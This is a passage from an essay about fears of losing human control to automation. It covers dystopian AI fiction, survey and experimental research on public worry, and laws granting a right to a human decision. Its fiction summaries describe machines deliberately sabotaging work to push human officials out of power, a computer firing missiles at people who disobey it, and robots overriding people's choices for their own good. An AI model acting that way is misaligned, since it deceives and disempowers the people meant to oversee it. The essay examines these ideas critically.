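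Krook's analogy is a conservatorship, in which a judge gives someone else control over the affairs of a person who can't manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money and her work, even while she was performing on world tours. Krook thinks advanced AI could put all of humanity in that position for its own good, and that better finances or a better love life wouldn't make up for the loss of control.

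Krook answers the argument for banning human driving with an example. On a rainy Sunday night you want to go to your best friend's birthday party, but your car is programmed to prevent harm and refuses to take you. A taxi driver might refuse too, but you could call another one. If every car applied the same rule, you would have to stay at home. Sparrow and Howard's argument doesn't require such a car, because it restricts who drives and still lets passengers choose where to go. Krook worries that a government that bans human driving for safety will find it hard to explain why it won't restrict trips for the same reason. This slippery-slope argument needs one of the mechanisms Volokh described to make the second restriction more likely once the first is accepted.

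Krook offers little evidence that institutions will behave this way. A conservatorship is meant to be a last resort for a person whom a court finds incapable, and a person isn't incapable just because a machine would choose a better pension. A judge also ended Spears's conservatorship after she objected and her fans campaigned against it. Krook treats the loss of autonomy as a harm that no reward can make up for, but people give up some autonomy all the time, for instance when they let a surgeon make decisions during an operation. His claim is more convincing if he means losing control of nearly everything at once.

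### How earlier safety devices became compulsory

Earlier safety devices became compulsory, but less smoothly than either argument suggests. American regulators required seat belts in new cars from 1968, yet most drivers ignored them. Because of a new federal standard, many 1974 models wouldn't start until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated this so much that within months Congress stopped regulators from requiring it. In 1984, New York became the first state to require adults to wear belts. About nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear them, though New Hampshire still doesn't require adults to.

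The American rule on airbags, by contrast, became less strict. The United States required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, but some had killed children and small adults as they inflated, so regulators began letting people with good reasons apply for a switch to turn them off. Since July 2024, all new cars in the European Union have needed a system that detects the speed limit and warns drivers who exceed it, but drivers can override it or turn it off. In both cases, governments made the device compulsory but let some or all people choose not to use it.

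The spread of the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, is closer to the liability route. American anaesthetists made it a standard part of monitoring from 1990, and some insurers charged less to doctors who used it. In 1993 a trial with 20,802 surgical patients found that the oximeter detected many more drops in oxygen but didn't clearly reduce complications. Anaesthetists kept using it, perhaps sensibly, since deaths under anaesthesia were too rare for even that trial to detect a modest benefit. A medical device can become compulsory in practice before anyone has shown that patients do better with it.

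Krook's prediction fits aviation best. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were flying towards each other over Überlingen in Germany. The airliner's automatic collision alarm called for a climb, but an air traffic controller told the crew to descend, and they did. The cargo crew also descended, following their own alarm, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, then made clear that pilots should follow the alarm even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

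That rule puts a machine's instruction above a human's, and it probably saves lives. It is also very narrow, since it applies only for the few seconds when two aircraft are dangerously close, and pilots may still disobey the alarm if following it would endanger the plane. Aviation authorities could make it that narrow because everyone agrees that planes shouldn't collide. Ruth's doctors would find it much harder to agree on when a program should overrule an old woman who wants to go home.

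## Do dystopian stories cause the worry?

Krook's car, which refuses to take its owner to a party on a wet night, resembles machines in older fiction. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots stop people from driving because driving is dangerous. People who dismiss fears about automation often say the fears come from such stories. If they are right, better information about the software might reassure people more than any safeguard would.

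### What the stories describe

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and get food, music and conversation by pressing buttons. Each engineer knows one part of the Machine, and there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the music and the bath water go wrong, people complain for a while and then get used to it. Eventually the equipment that repairs the Machine breaks too, and nobody can fix it.

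In Forster's story, people become dependent on a system and lose control because they lose knowledge. The fear about a ward where no doctor can set a discharge date is similar. But Forster's whole world relies on a single system with no backup. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, some hospitals postponed operations, but staff switched to paper while technicians repaired the computers, many by hand.

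Williamson's robots have orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They do the housework very well, then take away anything that might hurt someone. A girl gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. Unhappy people get brain surgery. The inventor can't correct any of this, because he designed the robots so that no human could tamper with them. The trouble comes from giving the robots one aim, with no exceptions and no way for people to refuse. Williamson leaves out the arguments that real safety rules provoke. In Europe, such arguments led to a speed warning that drivers can switch off.

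Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is much friendlier to machines. Four of them run the world's economy, and human officials notice small mistakes, such as a canal that falls behind schedule. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the machines are making these mistakes on purpose, to ease their opponents out of influential jobs. The officials keep their titles but can no longer change anything important. Calvin thinks this may be wonderful. She says humanity never had a say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces it didn't understand. Tyler Cowen made a similar point by asking when humans were ever in control. Asimov's happy ending depends on the assumption that the machines know what is good for humanity.

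In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer fires some when people disobey it, and the film ends with it promising to abolish war and famine. The government hands over control in one deliberate, irreversible decision rather than through a series of small steps. Someone who took the film as a guide would watch for a dramatic announcement and might miss a few lines in a software update that gave a system more control.

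*WALL-E* (2008) is about commerce. A company called Buy n Large has ruined the Earth and put its customers on a spaceship, where they float in chairs, drink their meals and wear whatever colour the advertisements recommend. The autopilot still follows a secret order that the company's chief executive gave 700 years earlier. The film doesn't explain where the passengers get their money, or why the company advertises to people who can't shop anywhere else. It also presents deskilling as easy to reverse, since a captain who has never steered the ship takes back control within a day or so.

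None of these five stories contains anything like the opioid alert in Practice Fusion's software, the closure of a welfare office, or an insurer that charges doctors more for working without a tool. These are some of the ways people have come under the influence of automated systems, or might, but they offer little drama for a film.

### Can a film change policy?

*Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) argues that dystopian fiction does damage because it "conditions the ground for public policy debates", leading governments to regulate against hypothetical worst cases and hold up useful technology. Other critics make a slippery-slope argument of their own, with regulation as the first step, when they warn that a temporary pause on AI development could be hard to lift once people were used to it.

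Films sometimes get policymakers' attention. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether this could really happen. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year. In 2023 Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain before he signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said the film gave Biden more to worry about, but Biden had already seen fake images of himself and heard AI imitate people's voices.

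In Reagan's case, the film drew his attention to a real weakness, so a worry caused by a story may still be correct. Two anecdotes about presidents are also weak evidence about the public, which is the subject of most of the research.

### Do people who know the stories worry more?

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain a few years before ChatGPT existed. They showed those who had heard of AI four hopeful and four fearful statements about what it might do. They asked these respondents whether they had come across each idea before, how they felt about it and whether they thought it would come true.

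| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Lead people to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
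| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The idea that people might prefer AI to human company worried as many respondents as over-reliance did, although far fewer had heard of it. If familiar stories caused the concern, the best-known fears should worry people most. People seem able to dislike an idea the first time they meet it. But this comparison is between ideas, so it can't show whether people who had heard a particular story worried more than those who hadn't. Cave and colleagues also note that the wording of those two statements overlapped. None of the eight statements covers profit or compulsory use, so the survey includes only part of what the kidney patients and others feared.

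When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction. A quarter mentioned robots, though, and they may have got that idea from films without saying so.

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and interviewed 1,205 of them again six months later. When asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% named something from science fiction. They were no more or less supportive of AI than others, after adjusting for factors such as age, education and politics. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous, and their support for it didn't change significantly more over the six months than other people's.

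Technology news had a clearer link to support. On a scale from 0 to 4, support rose by about 0.3 points more among people who followed such news nearly every day than among those who rarely did. News coverage of AI was mostly favourable at the time, so it may have shifted opinion, but people who are warming to a technology may also read more about it.

Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. The study's equation links each step up in viewing to a fall of about a quarter of a point for people who talked about technology almost daily but seldom followed the news about it, and to a rise of about a fifth of a point for people with the opposite habits. Few people are at either extreme, and such combinations explained less than 1% of the differences in people's later attitudes.

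Comparisons between groups also fit badly with the idea that stories cause fear. In the British survey, more men than women had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans (48% against 39%). But in Brewer and colleagues' American survey, women were less supportive of AI than men. Matthew Nisbet and Robert Goidel found in 2007 that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of therapeutic cloning, another technology usually portrayed negatively on screen.

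Countries also tell different stories about intelligent machines. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* reports that British media most often use the Terminator to represent them, while in Japan the most common figure is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared 467 people from seven countries and found that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests. The Americans were the most positive, although *The Terminator* is an American film. These results don't fit a simple version of the theory, which would predict that Japanese people feel better about robots. However, about half the participants came from online groups for owners and fans of a robot dog, so they were not typical of their countries.

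### What happened in experiments

Unlike surveys, experiments can separate the effect of films from the kind of person who watches them, because researchers decide at random who sees what.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, writing on the politics site Good Authority, describe a survey in which they asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made people no more opposed to them. The survey also asked which science-fiction films people had seen, with this question coming before the weapons questions for half the sample and after them for the other half. Reminding people of the films had no significant effect overall.

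People who had seen a lot of these films were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first. The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the films caused the opposition. Because the order of the questions was random, there is some evidence that asking about the films first increased opposition, but this applies only to the keenest viewers, and results for a small part of a sample often fail to replicate. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter concludes that campaigners against the weapons are "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

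In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used the March 2020 survey to test the effects of both words and pictures. Some people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both claims and some neither. Each person also saw either menacing film AIs (the Terminator, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films), a friendly-looking robot, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, or no picture.

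On the same scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no sentence. The gap between the two sentences was 0.17 standard deviations, which means that a random reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a random reader of the frightening one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

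The menacing pictures had no significant effect by themselves but had a small effect in combination with the sentences. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who got the frightening sentence with the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who got the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri. Film images may change people's minds only when someone explains what they mean.

Longer texts can change readers' views more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One extract compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong. The results on safety testing were about 37 times more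 likely if views had shifted than if they hadn't, and the results on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely. These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the shift.

The result was inconclusive on whether humans risk losing control of AI, the question closest to the slippery-slope fear. Views about AI replacing human workers barely changed. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers with their earlier ones, so some readers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The session took 38 minutes on average, and nobody checked whether the change lasted until the following week. The packet was also non-fiction, so the study shows that a direct warning can change minds quickly, but not that a film can.

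Fiction has measurably affected people's attitudes on other subjects. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games*. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but didn't reduce their trust in politics. The experiments didn't test stories about AI, but if those work similarly, they might affect what people are prepared to do about AI more than how frightened they are.

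All these experiments measure only the effect of one more exposure, a weakness that favours the critics of dystopian fiction. By 2020, even the participants who saw no picture of the Terminator had grown up with the character. If the first twenty years of films had already caused the worry, another picture would add little. To measure the total effect, researchers would need people who had never come across the idea, and they are hard to find.

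### Words for a worry

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) quotes a student in Budapest who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students who weren't studying science or technology, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what the student actually expected.

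The students easily imagined bad futures. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another feared that people would feel useless, "sitting at home all day like in WALL-E". The good futures they described were mostly vague or close to the present, with better hospitals and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them.

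But only two of them thought science fiction highly realistic. Six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most said it exaggerates something true. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few had reacted against the gloom and become more hopeful. Students in the later group relied less on films and more on their own use of tools such as ChatGPT.

Interviews with sixty students in one city can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest that people use stories to describe a worry that may have started elsewhere. A student can mention *WALL-E*, for example, to describe comfort, dependence and idleness all at once. Drezner notes in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that experts do this too, because history offers few real examples of a new technology threatening everyone.

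Vicsek and Pinter point out that listeners may dismiss a warning about a real concern because it sounds like a film. The kidney patient in Germany called the worst part of his own prediction "very dystopian", as if to apologise for it, but researchers have tested doctors for much the same decline he predicted.

Some campaigners against AI risk dislike the films for the same reason. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says that every early article about the group's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She complains that people then imagine a machine with evil intentions, which real systems don't have. Neither Ruth's discharge program nor the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires evil intentions.

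### Where else the worry could come from

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American pollster, has asked whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was still 50% in June 2025, when 10% of the 5,023 people surveyed were more excited. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

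*The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it can't easily explain a jump of 14 points in eight months. ChatGPT had been public for about two weeks when Pew did the December survey. By August, many people had tried it or read about it, and AI researchers and executives had publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction. People may take an old film more seriously once a computer can hold a conversation, but then the new technology is at least part of the cause.

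People also object more to letting AI make a decision than to letting it help with one, and they don't need to have seen a film like *Colossus* to do so. In the December 2022 survey, 41% of Americans opposed letting AI review job applications, while 71% opposed letting it make the final hiring decision and only 7% favoured it.

Money is an obvious source of worry. In a 2026 King's College London survey of 2,000 members of the British public, 57% expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*. Only 7% thought the gains would be shared fairly, and about six in ten thought they would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed innovation. These answers concern jobs and wealth rather than loss of control, but they show how little people trust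 the companies that would do the automating.

Computing blames AI companies for frightening the public with their own predictions. Nearly six in ten people agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. This doesn't show that he persuaded them, since they may have agreed because of what they saw at work. Still, if stories are making people afraid for their jobs, those stories may come from chief executives' interviews.

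Distrust predated ChatGPT. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 62% said they couldn't influence how AI develops. One respondent wrote that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks". In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and linked concern about AI to factors including experience with tools such as ChatGPT, trust in science, gender and a general preference for caution about new technology. Like the findings of the viewing surveys, these are correlations and don't establish causes.

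Most people don't picture AI as a monster, either. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected metaphors for AI from about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Some called it a thief and others a tool, a friend or a library, but overall the metaphors were warm and suggested competence. They became warmer over the period, although Pew's figures for concern hardly changed. People can apparently like a chatbot and still worry about what it might lead to, as many of the kidney patients did with the software their doctors might use.

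### Do extreme stories hide ordinary problems?

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, warned that false fears could misdirect public debate, lead to bad regulation and stop people from adopting useful technology. It said talk of humanoid robots might overshadow existing problems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into gripping stories. It was just as critical of exaggerated hopes. The Royal Society based these warnings on discussions at four workshops with more than 150 experts and didn't measure whether the public was distracted.

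Many others have said the same about serious predictions of catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. In general, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

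That is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a compatible result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and concern rose when the messages were about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. Some of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, so they have a practical interest in knowing which message works, and perhaps in finding that one does.

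Hoes and Gilardi used headlines rather than films, and they measured concern. Attention may be more limited than concern. A member of parliament can worry about both rogue AI and hospital software, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. A local newspaper with a single health reporter has to make the same choice, and "Could AI wipe us out?" will probably get more readers than an article on why Ruth's hospital raised its discharge threshold from 10% to 15%.

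## What protects people who want a human to decide?

If Ruth did find out that her hospital had raised its discharge threshold, she might ask it to keep the program out of her case, let her speak to somebody, have a doctor check the date, or tell her why the program chose Thursday. People often call all of these a "right to a human", but a law can grant one without the others. A receptionist who answers her call may be unable to change the date, and a doctor may recheck it without telling her anything.

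### Refusing an automated decision

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subjected to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. A refused loan usually counts, but a film recommendation doesn't. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so people don't have to object before it protects them.

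The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the whole decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. To use health records or other sensitive data in such a decision, it needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. So many borrowers cannot refuse an automated decision and can only challenge it afterwards.

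The word "solely" leaves a bigger gap. If Ruth's doctor considers the suggested date and approves it, Article 22 normally doesn't apply. The court narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, so a company that supplies scores can break the rule even when somebody else makes the final decision.

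In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of permitted decisions. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The current wording applies until such a change becomes law.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and provide human intervention if they ask. The old restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data, which includes health data, so patients keep more protection than borrowers.

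Someone who fears a slippery slope could point out that within eight years of the GDPR taking effect, Britain went from banning automated decisions with some exceptions to allowing them with safeguards. A supporter of the change could answer that the borrower still gets a person to look at her case, and that most people who are approved for a loan in 30 seconds don't want to wait for a person.

California's privacy agency has written rules that come closer to a right to refuse. They cover businesses above a certain size that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must tell people in advance and let them opt out. But a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The rules make further exceptions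 for hiring and allocating work. They also exclude government agencies, most non-profit organisations and most medical records, so Ruth probably couldn't use them at a Californian hospital.

### Reaching a person

The law firm Arthur Cox's *Distance Marketing Reforms* (2026) describes a new EU right for people who buy financial services at a distance, such as insurance or a loan bought online. If the seller uses a tool such as a chatbot or automated financial advice, the customer can ask for a person before signing, and in justified cases afterwards. The person must use the same language as the information the seller gave before the contract. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026), published in July by the Irish radio station Newstalk, made the rule sound much wider than it is by reporting that shoppers would soon have a right to a person instead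 of a chatbot.

EU countries had to apply this right from 19 June 2026. Ireland's finance minister signed the country's regulations two weeks late, on 3 July, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026). The regulations cover financial services, not ordinary shopping such as buying or returning clothes. According to a European Parliament summary, the right exists to help customers understand how a contract would affect their finances. The person on the phone therefore doesn't need the power to approve the loan.

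The EU may adopt a wider right to a human contact. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law aimed mostly at manipulative design. In a press release from her party, the SPÖ (2026), the Austrian MEP Elisabeth Grossmann welcomed the proposal and singled out its right to a human contact as tangible progress. The European Parliament and the member states had not taken positions when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared the day after the proposal. If they pass the act as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

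California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, covers many more kinds of business. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual US revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California. During business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person by phone or chat, if the company offers those channels. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. It may not pass a chatbot off as a human.

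The law has many exemptions. It doesn't cover free services, even those that sell an upgrade, and its 15-minute target doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. Credit-reporting agencies are exempt, and so are phone and water services that comply with the state's existing service rules. Hospitals are exempt for nearly everything connected with providing or paying for care, including "discharge planning".

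A first violation costs up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $5,000 about every five minutes, so one fine would hardly matter. The fines could add up if courts counted each ignored customer as a separate violation, but only public prosecutors can bring a case, not customers.

The original bill was stricter. It required a person within five minutes and capped total hold time at ten, according to Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). In a letter on an early draft, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) complained that the bill wasn't limited to paid services. The version that passed covered only paid services and set much longer time limits.

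The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its biggest gap may be its definition of a customer service agent, which only requires a human who provides customer service or support. A company could connect someone in 12 minutes to an employee who reads out what the chatbot has already said. But the employee can still notice that a question makes no sense, or pass it to a colleague with more authority. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee worried most about people stuck in "chatbot purgatory" with urgent problems such as disputed debts. For them, reaching any human may be an improvement.

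### Having a decision checked or explained

Rights to human review usually begin after an automated decision, and the person has to ask for the review. Under the GDPR and the new British rules, they also apply only to fully automated decisions. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further for loans. Since 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if a loan officer approved whatever the computer recommended. The borrower can still be refused the loan after the review.

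California has a stricter rule for health insurers. Since January 2025, state-regulated insurers may use AI to sort requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. Patients don't need to ask for a human decision. But the rule would do little good if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, as ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors did.

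The EU's AI Act makes the organisations that build and use "high-risk" AI systems responsible for human oversight. These systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard their output or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. These duties don't give an applicant the right to have her own case reviewed.

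Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives someone seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of what part a high-risk system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human made the final choice with the system's help.

Both sets of duties were meant to start in August 2026. In May 2026, the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the oversight duties until December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission's plan for the delay left the right to an explanation in Article 86 unchanged but postponed the articles that define a high-risk system, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use that right yet.

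The GDPR already entitles people to some of the same information when a decision is fully automated. An Austrian customer was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to know, in terms she could follow, how her data had been used to reach that result. Giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her how the outcome would have changed if her data had been different.

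On Ruth's ward, that might mean telling her that the program would have chosen Saturday if her record had shown that she lived alone. She could then correct the record. But she has to know there is something to ask about. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that an AI system is being used in a way that affects them, and a right that depends on a request doesn't help people who don't know to make one.

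| Rule | Protection | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Refusal, with review under some exceptions | A significant decision made solely by a machine | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Review on request, and refusal mainly for sensitive data | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | In force |
| EU rule on financial services sold at a distance | Reaching a person | A chatbot or similar tool, mainly before signing | In force, though some countries were late |
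| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Review and explanation | A credit check that involves automated processing | Applies since 20 November |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can oversee | A high-risk system | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | A serious decision based on a listed high-risk system | Doubtful until the definitions apply |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Refusal or human appeal, and explanation | Software that replaces human decisions in certain fields | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
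| California's AB 1609 | Reaching a person | A customer's request to a very large company | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Reaching a person, among much else | Not settled | Proposal |

### Does human review work?

Most of these laws rely on a human reviewer at some point. The UK committee wrote in September 2026 that having a "human in the loop" is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement". It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that wasn't simply shaped by the system's output.

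In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) proposed three tests, which he calls controllability, authority and contestability. Crick advises a British government department on science but was writing in a personal capacity. Controllability means that a reviewer has good information, enough time, an understanding of how the system tends to fail, and a technical way to step in. Authority means that the reviewer has real permission to disagree. Contestability means that the person affected can find out that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge it, and take the challenge to someone who can act on it.

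Ruth's hospital could give its doctors plenty of time and full permission to cancel dates and still fail the third test. Ruth might not know that a program had picked her date, so she would never mention the stairs.

Poland's job centres show what happens when these conditions are missing. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Critics blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. The government dropped the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against part of it.

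Clerks may change few results because the software is nearly always right, so a low rate of changes doesn't prove that review failed. Suppose the software sorted 10,000 people and got 5% of them wrong. If clerks changed 60 results and each change corrected a mistake, 440 of the 500 mistakes would remain. If the software got only 0.6% wrong, the same 60 changes could have fixed every mistake. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check a random sample of the unchanged decisions.

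Reviewers can also make decisions worse by overriding a system's advice unfairly. The economist Alex Albright found that after Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores when setting bail, they overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

The most thorough critique is a 2022 article by Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some protected officials' discretion to overrule the software, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people can't reliably do what these policies require. He thought the policies could also do harm, because they make flawed software look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame for its mistakes to the clerk or nurse who failed to catch them. The UK committee described a similar problem,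 in which large developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and to produce evidence that its staff could oversee it in the way the agency proposed. The public would then get a chance to reject the plan. This might have stopped the Polish system, or at least forced somebody to test the clerks first. It would also delay useful software, and agencies have never had to prove that their officials decide well without software.

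I think Green is right about reviewers who only glance at the same information the machine used, but his argument applies less well to appeals. According to the health research group KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, and many of the original refusals involved no automation. Still, a second look often changed the answer, perhaps because somebody had sent in new information or because the reviewer expected an argument. The weakness is that nobody challenged the other 88% of refusals.

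### Would a better machine be a better right?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers four possible reasons for such a right and concludes that none justifies a general one. The reasons are that humans might be more accurate overall, that people might need a human to take part and hear reasons, that machine decisions might not be properly reasoned or individual, and that automation might harm society more widely. Huq responds that humans are often less accurate and more biased, that their reasons can also be hard to see, and that a machine's decision can come with a hearing. In most cases where machines are suitable at all, he would prefer people to have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

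In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its percentages match what happens. Of 1,000 patients whom the discharge program gives a 12% chance of returning to hospital, about 120 should return. Huq's right is also meant to deal with privacy, discrimination and fair procedure, and it needs to, because calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 12% of all patients return, a program that gives everyone a score of 12% is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish Ruth from a healthy 30-year-old.

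Calibration can also conflict with other kinds of fairness. Suppose patients who live alone return to hospital more often than those who don't. Researchers proved in 2016 that, unless a score predicts perfectly, it can't be calibrated for both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. A person still has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. Huq could accept that and reply that a hospital should make this choice once, in public, when it sets up the program. If each doctor chose, patients would get different answers depending on who was on duty.

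Other critics think human decisions have value beyond their accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, as a juror who may one day be a defendant is and a program is not. This argument is strong for criminal trials, their main concern. It seems weaker for a discharge date, and weaker still for a credit limit, where most people would probably take the more accurate answer.

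Huq's right would also be harder for one person to use than the cruder right to a human decision. Ruth can tell whether a doctor has listened to her, but she would need more than one date to judge whether a program is well calibrated. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders discovered how much it missed. Huq's right would therefore depend on a regulator, a researcher or a group of patients with access to thousands of records.

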